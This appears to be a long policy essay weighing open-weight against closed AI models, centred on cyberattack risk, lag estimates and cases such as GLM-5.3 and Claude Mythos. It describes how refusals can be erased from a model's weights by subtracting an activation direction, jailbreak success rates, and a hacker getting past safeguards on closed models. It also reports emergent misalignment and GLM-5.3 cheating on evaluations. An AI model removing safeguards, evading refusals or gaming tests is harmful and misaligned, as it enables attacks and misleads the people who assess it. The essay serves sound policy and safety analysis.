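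The blogger Scott Alexander thought supporters had exaggerated GLM-5.2's part. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he pointed out that the attacker had already got what it wanted when GLM-5.2 analyzed a record of the attack. The model explained some of the details but did not identify the culprit. Alexander also noted that Hugging Face's business benefits when open models become more popular. His objection counts against the exaggerated accounts, but Hugging Face claimed in its original disclosure only that the model had helped with the analysis. That help was still useful, because a company needs to find out which passwords an intruder has stolen to know which ones to replace.

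The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders, but weaker evidence that publishing weights helps defenders more than attackers. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it did not know whether the attacker was using a closed model or an open one with no restrictions. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reported a security company's complaint that Hugging Face is itself a major distributor of models with no safety layer, which people had downloaded 22 million times in 30 days. Someone could also welcome the release of GLM-5.2 and still want developers to withhold a more dangerous model. To answer this objection, supporters of open weights would have to show that defenders need the most dangerous models too, and need to hold the weights themselves.

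### Would vetted access have been enough?

A closed provider can relax its safeguards for defenders it has vetted, and Anthropic already had a programme for this. Around the time of the attack, Anthropic offered the programme free to security professionals, but it covered only Opus and Sonnet models and required participants to let Anthropic retain their data. If Hugging Face had enrolled beforehand, it might have been able to use Opus for more of the work. After the breach, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its own programme for trusted defenders.

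Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had grown by October 2026. Its lowest tier covers incident response and malware analysis and is open to individual researchers as well as companies. Anthropic aims to decide on applications to this tier within two days, which would be half the length of a four-day attack. But a security team can apply before an attack, just as it can follow Hugging Face's advice to install and test an open-weight model in advance.

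Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at the security training organisation SANS and a co-author of a review of the incident, was unconvinced: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Anthropic warns that approved users may still get some refusals, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at its sole discretion. Approved users must also let Anthropic keep their data, with some exceptions. A hospital or government ministry may be unable to accept that during a breach.

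OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* proposes a more precise form of vetting. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops technology for sharing data under controls, thinks the underlying problem was that the provider could not check where the logs came from. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own servers and that an authorised team was studying them, the provider could have allowed that one task and kept its other safeguards. OpenMined also says that users of a closed model get monitoring for abuse, quick repairs, and a company they can hold to account, while users of an open model don't.

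Hugging Face could probably have done much of this analysis with vetted access. Such access suits organisations that lack the hardware to run a large model, including many of the small ones that Delangue says open models will help. It is of little use to defenders whom American companies will not approve, or who cannot let their data leave their own systems.

### Research on downloaded models

Three results show what safety researchers have done with direct access to models' weights.

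In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models. They recorded each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. Erasing that direction made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This helps explain why trained-in refusals are fragile. It also gave anyone with the weights a way to remove those refusals with little compute and no retraining.

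Researchers used the weights of open models such as Vicuna-7B to calculate which changes to a string of text would make the models more likely to comply with a harmful request. The resulting strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Supporters of withholding weights count this against open weights, but supporters of openness can answer that the closed companies learned of a weakness that criminals might otherwise have found first.

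The third concerns a failure of training that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes became hostile on unrelated subjects, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. They found this in GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so noticing the problem did not require open weights. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, then looked for the cause inside an open-weight Qwen model. They found a direction in its activations associated with the hostile behaviour, and removing it greatly reduced that behaviour, even in versions fine-tuned on different data.

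Closed companies can do such work on their own models, or give approved outsiders access, as Seger and colleagues proposed. Published weights let anyone with enough computing power repeat an experiment and check the result.

None of the three results needed the weights of a frontier model. The Qwen model had 14 billion parameters, about 1/200 as many as Kimi K3. The research argument is therefore strongest for models that few safety researchers want to withhold. It would extend to dangerous models if the most important failures, such as a model deceiving its developers, appeared only in the most capable ones. Even then, Amodei disputes that publishing weights necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and the work on refusal shows why, since the same discovery helps both people who design safeguards and people who remove them.

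### Power over access

If the best models stay closed, a few companies decide who may use them, and governments can put pressure on those companies. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) uses the events of that spring to make this argument. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave it only to selected organisations to repair their systems. In June it released Fable 5, a public version with extra safeguards. Anthropic sent requests flagged as cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model and notified the user. It also did this for suspected distillation, but without notifying the user. Researchers protested, and two days after the launch Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

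The next day Amazon warned White House officials that users could get around Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule too complex to comply with and withdrew both models for all users. The administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the Stimson Center thinks a government could use such controls to punish a company as well as to protect the public. Other countries learned that Washington could cut off their access to American AI.

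Nobody could have withdrawn a downloaded model in this way. Supporters of withholding weights see that as a danger, while supporters of openness see it as protection against a government or company that abuses its position. OpenMined cites reports that some developers are moving towards open weights for this reason.

However, publishing weights spreads power only to those who can run them, including authoritarian governments. Amodei's alternative is to restrain powerful companies through courts and regulators, which does not give criminals access to the companies' models. A supporter of openness may reply that courts work slowly, and that a university or a small country can afford to run a large model even if it could never afford to train one. Which approach seems safer depends largely on whether one is more afraid of abuse by the few who control a closed model or by the many who could download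 an open one.

The Stimson Center also argues that restrictions divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable systems, which will soon have to withstand open models as capable as the restricted ones. But it concedes that temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Seger and colleagues held a similar view, wanting dangerous models withheld until defences improved. The two differ mainly over how long restrictions should last and who should decide.

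### When closed systems fail

Keeping weights private does not keep a model safe. Users can trick it into ignoring its safeguards, as Amazon's warning about Fable illustrated, and thieves can steal the weights. Its developer can also make mistakes that outsiders don't see. Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and the public found out five days later because OpenAI said so. Supporters of openness add that theft could give attackers a model's weights while most defenders still lack them.

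But a provider can still act after something goes wrong. OpenAI deactivated the unreleased prototype involved in the breach and restricted researchers' access to it. It couldn't have done either to copies on other people's computers. A government that steals a model also has reason to keep it to itself, whereas publication gives it to every government and criminal at once. And the developer of a stolen model could still give defenders access to the original, as Anthropic gave them access to Mythos.

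The failures of closed systems are therefore a reason not to trust a model merely because it is closed. They support outside inspection, rules on reporting accidents and better protection of weights, all of which a company could accept without publishing its weights. They are a reason for open release only if those measures would fail, or if the closed model leaks so easily that publishing it would add little harm.

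### Lambert's reply to the alarm over Mythos

After seeing what Mythos could do, some people wanted to restrict open models before one matched it. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (Interconnects, April 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert called this an overreaction. Similar alarm arose when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and both times it passed. Lambert thinks critics wrongly assume that open models will always trail closed ones by the same interval, and that they turn a specific worry about hacking into a case against open weights in general. He considers a delay of 6 to 18 months a blessing, because society can watch what closed models do before open ones catch up.

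Lambert also doubts that many people could use an open-weight Mythos. An attacker would need the weights, software that lets the model use tools effectively, and the computers to run it. He guessed that a model of that size might have 8 trillion parameters and need about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, at roughly $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to treat these figures as fact. In his view, the best attackers would get better tools, but "it won't be handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet". However, a criminal group that expects to steal millions could pay $10,000 a day. Open models have also grown since Lambert put the largest at around 1 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, is nearly three times that size.

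Lambert concedes more than his title suggests. He finds the threat to computer systems far more tangible than earlier fears about GPT-4, and accepts that hacking ability may be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights becomes morally grey. He expects open models to stay fairly close to the frontier in programming, because developers can train them on public code. He also suspects that most hacking skill comes from programming. He did not know how much specialist knowledge had gone into Mythos, or how many flaws defenders could fix during a few months of private access.

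He still thought it too soon to stop releasing open models. He argued that strong open models just below the danger level make the danger easier to assess, and that the world should not have to rely on one private company to judge the security of its infrastructure. He also argued that if one country banned open models, another would become the centre of the technology. He asked researchers to measure whether open models were keeping pace in hacking, and to check independently how much Mythos had helped defenders. If open models were keeping pace and Mythos had helped little, he wanted to know how to monitor open models' hacking abilities and, if necessary, regulate them.

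## The case for judging each release by the risk it adds

Lambert asked researchers to measure how well open models could hack before anyone restricted them. Some researchers would judge every release by such measurements. They think open-weight models differ too much for "open or closed?" to have a single answer. According to the Centre for Future Generations, some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others. The Centre wants tiers of access that depend on how safe a developer has shown a model to be.

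Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the best-known method for these judgements in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They assess marginal risk, meaning how much open models add to the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models and older technologies such as web search. The 25 authors include academics and staff of Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same test in its 2024 report on open weights.

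### One example in six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, a method from computer security. One of their examples is automated vulnerability detection, in which a program searches software for flaws that an attacker could use.

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to groups backed by a government.
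2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for probing a system's defences. They also had a natural advantage, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies arrange their defences in layers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the rest. They also search their own software with the same tools and pay outsiders to report flaws.
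4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. Providers could monitor closed models more easily, but would struggle to tell an attacker from a company checking its own software.
5. Ask how easily defenders could counter any added risk. They could use language models too. Researchers had already used them to make a fuzzer test more of a program's code, and Google was using them to explain what malicious files do.
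6. State the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. They also assumed that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk to be low, but that answer to the fourth step is now out of date. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a report from Anthropic, found that the open-weight GLM-5.3 can build complete, working exploits by itself. The assumptions in the sixth step also need checking before anyone relies on the 2024 judgment.

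Kapoor and colleagues got a different result when they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, where they found the marginal risk considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people with no special skill could now produce them with an open image model fine-tuned on pictures of the victim. The models run on a phone or laptop, which makes their spread hard to stop. The researchers thought the most practical defences were to remove the fine-tuned models and the images from the sites that spread them.

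Kapoor and colleagues also graded seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks, for example, did not assess the existing risk or give evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show that open models make society less safe.

The fourth step may turn up no evidence either way about a new ability. A supporter of open release can say that nobody has shown any added risk, so the developer may publish. The Centre for Future Generations would require the developer to show first that the risks are manageable, and warns that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. People can therefore accept the whole framework and still disagree about who must supply the missing evidence.

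Kapoor and colleagues say their framework cannot settle a release decision alone. It does not compare benefits with risks, or cover dangers nobody has yet thought of. They also leave out the possibility that AI systems will escape human control, which they call speculative. Many safety researchers consider that the main danger, so a finding of low marginal risk may not reassure them.

### When small additions accumulate

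Several releases could each add little risk but together add a lot, because each one becomes part of what is "already available" when someone assesses the next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10 serious attacks a year before any release, and a developer is allowed to publish a model that adds no more than 2.

| Release | Attacks a year before | Attacks a year after | Added by this release | Added since the start |
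|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 12 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 14 | 16 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 16 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 18 | 20 | 2 | 10 |

Every release obeys the rule, but the number of attacks still doubles because the rule limits each addition and not the total. The measurements are correct, since the five additions sum to 10.

A similar problem arises when two developers have equally capable models. Suppose that publishing either model would add 5 attacks a year, and that publishing the other as well would add no more. If developer A thinks B will publish with probability *q*, A expects its own release to add 5(1 − *q*) attacks, which is within the limit of 2 when *q* is at least 0.6. The same calculation applies to B. Both may therefore publish if each thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to do so, but both must hold back if each thinks the likelihood is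 only 50 per cent, because each then expects to add 2.5 attacks. As in the earlier two-developer game, the outcome for the same models depends on what the developers believe about each other.

One reply is to measure every release against a fixed starting point. Kapoor and colleagues allow this, since they accept baselines other than the present situation, including hypothetical ones. By this measure, the second release in the table fails because it brings the total to 4 attacks a year. But holding it back would prevent only 2 of them, because nobody can recall the first model. A fixed baseline therefore tracks the total but overstates how many attacks the second developer could prevent. A shared limit on the total would avoid this, but the developers would have to agree on who may use it up. Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework can identify a need for coordination without bringing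 it about.

A more hopeful reply is that defences also improve. If defenders learn to stop 2 more attacks a year between one release and the next, the number of attacks a year falls back to 10 each time and the added risk doesn't accumulate. The objection then holds in practice only if dangerous releases arrive faster than defences against them.

### Greenblatt's estimate of costs and benefits

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) weighed the benefits that the six steps leave out. Greenblatt is a safety researcher who worries most about AI takeover, a loss of human control that could kill most people. He published the post on 9 June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make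 and use weapons of mass destruction. Biological weapons were the main concern. Greenblatt asked what would happen if developers published the weights of models with this ability.

Greenblatt estimated that such releases would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world where only well-guarded closed models had the ability. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. He put the deaths from Covid-19 at about 30 million, and thought the releases would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". A rise of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 takes a rise of about a third of a percentage point, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than Covid-19. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent terrorists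 there are. For comparison, a commenter, Vasco Grilo, estimated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics already kill an average of 2.4 million people a year at today's population.

At $1 million to $10 million a life, the cost would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary benefits of publishing weights are that large. He still thinks the releases would probably do more good than harm, because they could reduce the risk of takeover by helping outside safety research and showing the public what AI can do. He puts the chance of takeover at roughly 30 per cent and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity.

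Greenblatt does not calculate how much open models would have to reduce this danger to offset the deaths they cause, but it can be worked out from his figures. Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so a year of open models that causes 100,000 deaths would have to prevent one in 16,000 of those deaths. For someone who expected AI to kill only 0.01 per cent of humanity, or about 800,000 people, it would have to prevent one in eight. A capabilities researcher who accepts the estimate for biological weapons but considers takeover far-fetched therefore has more reason than Greenblatt to oppose these releases.

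An effect of one part in 16,000 is small, and it could be in the opposite direction. Open models help outside researchers make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. He believes the effect on safety research and public awareness is larger, but says he does not fully justify this. He also says the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

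He expects open release to become harmful once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps by making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and keep operating without human help. He thinks the same is probably true of models that greatly speed up research on new biological weapons, though he is less sure.

Greenblatt does not campaign for release even at the lower level, because it would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also advises people who fear takeover not to campaign against it, since they would put a lot of effort into fighting releases that probably help them. He would rather press companies to keep their safety commitments and be honest about the dangers. He also wants them to remove virology data from the training of open models and support better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

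### Using the lag to prepare

Open-weight models usually match closed ones some months later. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner argued that society should use those months to prepare for dangerous abilities to spread. She was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping such abilities from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards.

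Toner objects that this becomes harder every year. Training the best model costs more and more, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to stop anyone from having a model that could help a novice attack the power grid, it must eventually watch people with a good gaming computer. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to monitor anyone with a large enough plot of land.

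Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders could help operators of critical infrastructure improve their security, build the best AI into defensive software, or stockpile protective equipment. Toner offers these as examples and says she is not an expert in computer security or biosecurity. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already called for such work because controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

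Toner values the months during which the most advanced models stay private, and would accept limited measures to lengthen that period. Better forecasts would also help, because defenders could start earlier. In her experience, many people who call for nonproliferation turn out to want something similar, such as a delay of a year or two, and are at least as worried about takeover as about terrorism. But in public they seem to be asking for permanent and highly invasive controls against misuse. Toner blames this mismatch for "bitter debates and serious misunderstandings".

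Her argument applies to misuse, and she is much less confident that society could adapt to the risk of takeover. She also accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a way to make already public models much better at hacking. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

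### How long is the lag?

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate for hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and had them attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from February, but on the simulated networks it got only about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

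Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into an index of general ability. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) makes a similar comparison as of 3 December, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

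| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models of January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
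| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8–10 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best US open model | 177 days |

The choice of test explains some of the differences. Open models do better on public tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the questions. Epoch AI gives this as a reason its own figure may be too low. Long attacks also demand more than short tasks. AISI could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan, and it treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. Even two indexes from the same company, Artificial Analysis, can disagree. The one Raschka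 used put Kimi K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the other put it ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

The estimates also depend on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 rises from four months to six if an open model must outscore a closed one, not just come within the margin of error. Raschka's method measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score, so it can give a short lag even when the open model trails the best closed one. Suppose the best closed model scores 300 until June, when a new one scores 340. An open model that scores 310 in August is two months behind by his method, though it has not caught up with the June model. If another open model reaches 340 the following January, catching up has taken seven months, which is how long defenders had to prepare for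 the June model's abilities.

Something like this may have happened in 2024. Raschka found that Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it that July. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, used different tests and found that open models did not match GPT-4o, released in May, until DeepSeek V3 came out in December.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December, because the lag grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Finally, these comparisons mostly leave out models that companies have not released, so the lag behind the leading laboratories' private models may be longer.

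An open model that is only a few months behind can also be much less capable when closed models are improving quickly. AISI put GLM-5.2 only four to seven months behind the frontier, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged it "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

It is not clear that the lag is shrinking overall. AISI's estimates for hacking fell between 2025 and mid-2026, while Epoch AI's average for general ability rose slightly. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag at 6 to 18 months throughout. Recent estimates for hacking, at least, are fairly close to each other. In October, Barry compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported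 that the gap had broadly held. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. This partly answers Lambert's question about whether open models were keeping pace in hacking.

When open models catch up, they can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did less well.

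Half a year is enough to repair some software. Fasano and colleagues report that defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable models reached attackers. But half a year is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so preparations against biological attacks would have to start before a closed model becomes dangerous, or rely on quicker measures. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer for known pathogens had already begun. By July of that year, Epoch AI's index put an open-weight Qwen model slightly above Claude Opus 4, the model that had prompted Greenblatt's estimate. The difference was within the margin of error, and a general score does not show whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

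## Evidence on cyberattacks

Hacking is the first risk of open-weight models for which people can check their forecasts against events. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at attacking software. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with similar skills. Supporters and critics of open release had both made predictions, and by early December they had three months of evidence.

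### What Mythos Preview could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that could let an outsider do something its makers did not intend. An exploit is working code that takes advantage of the flaw. Turning a vulnerability into an exploit can be hard, because programs such as web browsers have several layers of defence and an attacker may have to get through all of them.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, together with Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for defenders. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained Anthropic's reasons six weeks later in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). The model could find complex flaws, but they worried more that it could turn flaws into exploits and combine those into a complete attack.

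No public test in April was hard enough to measure this, so they used two released soon afterwards. ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, contains 41 past flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for one flaw, and must write an exploit for that flaw. A program then checks how far the model got on a scale of 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to taking control of the whole V8 process, which is roughly like taking over a browser tab. Every model tested could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview took control of the whole process for 21 of the 41 flaws, with six attempts at each. No other model did so for any of them under the same conditions.

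ExploitGym is broader, with 898 past flaws in many kinds of software. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, wrote 15. *ExploitGym* also reports 120 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so Anthropic was not the only company with such a model. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was the second model to carry out one of its simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

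Both tests leave out much of a real attack. The testers tell the model which flaw to use, and in the main ExploitGym runs they switched off some of the usual defences. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence and found a big jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. It traced some of the early scepticism to older tests that hid the difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview because both scored close to the maximum.

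### Predictions from the spring and summer

Both sides expected an open-weight equivalent of Mythos to take longer than it did. Lambert, who had called the alarm over Mythos an overreaction, wrote on Interconnects that spring, "I don't expect an open-weights Mythos this year." He thought the Chinese laboratories that publish the largest open models lacked the resources. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available in 6 to 12 months, which meant November at the earliest. GLM-5.3's weights came out in August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. That gap is within the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI had found between open and closed models at hacking.

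People also disagreed about what would happen next. On 28 April, Chmura (2026) predicted in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet patched, which would raise the risk of large disruptions to critical infrastructure.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe thought the danger had already arrived with GLM-5.2, the predecessor to GLM-5.3, which came out in June. Saxe argued that most cybercriminals are not held back by any single task, such as writing exploits. A model running privately on their own machines could help with many tasks at once, and a criminal could supervise a team of AI agents as they broke into a network and spread through it. On this view, a model's ExploitBench score is a poor guide to the harm it will do.

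A case from June shows how little skill such an attacker may need. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker whose working files reached the security firm OALABS. He carelessly revealed his name and location by editing his CV on a computer he had broken into. He still got into at least 14 companies by giving vague instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but none of the flags stopped him for long.

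Both models the attacker used were closed. Uren thinks the attacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a local computer, and calls the effort to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to focus on securing their own systems and those of private companies. Supporters of open release can point out that the safeguards on two leading closed models did little to protect the 14 companies. Supporters of withholding weights can answer that if an unskilled man did this much damage while providers were monitoring their models, others may do more without that monitoring.

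### GLM-5.3 and its testers

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.AI first gave the model to selected security partners, then published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation, under a licence that allows almost any use. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.AI had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. They also reported that Z.AI published the weights so that small security teams and open-source developers could have advanced defensive tools too, without needing permission from a few closed companies. On 17 August, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded by warning about open-weight models whose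 hacking skills are near the state of the art, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI ran its own exploit tests inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents. It restricted the model's internet access to prevent cheating and adjusted the ExploitGym time limits so that slower models were not at a disadvantage. Results in such tests depend heavily on the software around the model. Hanna Foerster, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, says in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that much of the danger comes from this software, which turns a chatbot into an agent that can act by itself. An attacker with better software might get better results from the same weights.

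In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks. The lead had changed twice since June. CAISI had rated GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 at hacking, and then found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 and scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench.

Anthropic's report, by Fasano and colleagues, followed on 29 September. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the report's main comparison. GLM-5.3 built working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12 per cent), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14 per cent). The 410 attempts correspond to ten at each of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would often produce a gap this size, so the two models were about equally good on this test.

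Fasano and colleagues also tested whether GLM-5.3 would help an attacker. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, depending on the technique. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that GLM-5.3 had significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, but that defenders could benefit from it too.

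Anthropic competes with Z.AI, so outside confirmation of these results matters. There is a good deal of it for GLM-5.3's abilities. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, had the model attempt 13 multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best performance Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, although GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the model's ability to develop attack code, and 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reported that it was more than twice that of the previous model.

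| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, August | Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5%, above Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Z.AI, August | Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | Behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models tested |
| Anthropic, September | Writing browser exploits | 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview |
| Irregular, October | 13 multi-stage attacks | Completed 3 at least once |
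| Japan's AI Safety Institute, October | Writing exploits | More than twice its predecessor's ability |

Results vary by task. A model can match Mythos Preview at writing an exploit for a flaw it has been shown and still fail at 10 of 13 longer attacks. Test scores can also be misleading when a model breaks the rules. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the same evaluation.

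The comparison of safeguards needs more care. The figures of 64 to 100 per cent matter most for attackers who lack the skill to retrain the model, and they show that Z.AI's safeguards would not have stopped these attackers either. But the Claude models' perfect record comes from Anthropic's own tests with a particular set of techniques. The hacker in Uren's account had got extensive help from an earlier Claude model with its safeguards on.

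### Lambert's claim of 6 October

Five weeks after Z.AI published the weights, Lambert argued that the alarm in April had been mistaken. He accepted that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, which he hadn't expected that year, but saw little public evidence that much had changed. If Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, he wrote, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that such a leak would have been bad for society and clearly increased cybersecurity incidents, but that it would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

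According to Lambert, the leading critics of open weights had in effect predicted that current open models would cause "substantial, not seen before AI harms by crippling our cyber infrastructure". He called this prediction falsifiable and thought the critics were "set up to be wrong".

The absence of a known catastrophe is some evidence for his view. If GLM-5.3 had let any competent criminal shut down a power grid, somebody would probably have tried it by October, and the public would have noticed. The evidence is weaker for less spectacular harm, because investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Blanco reported that, as of 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, but no provider has logs of what people did with downloaded copies.

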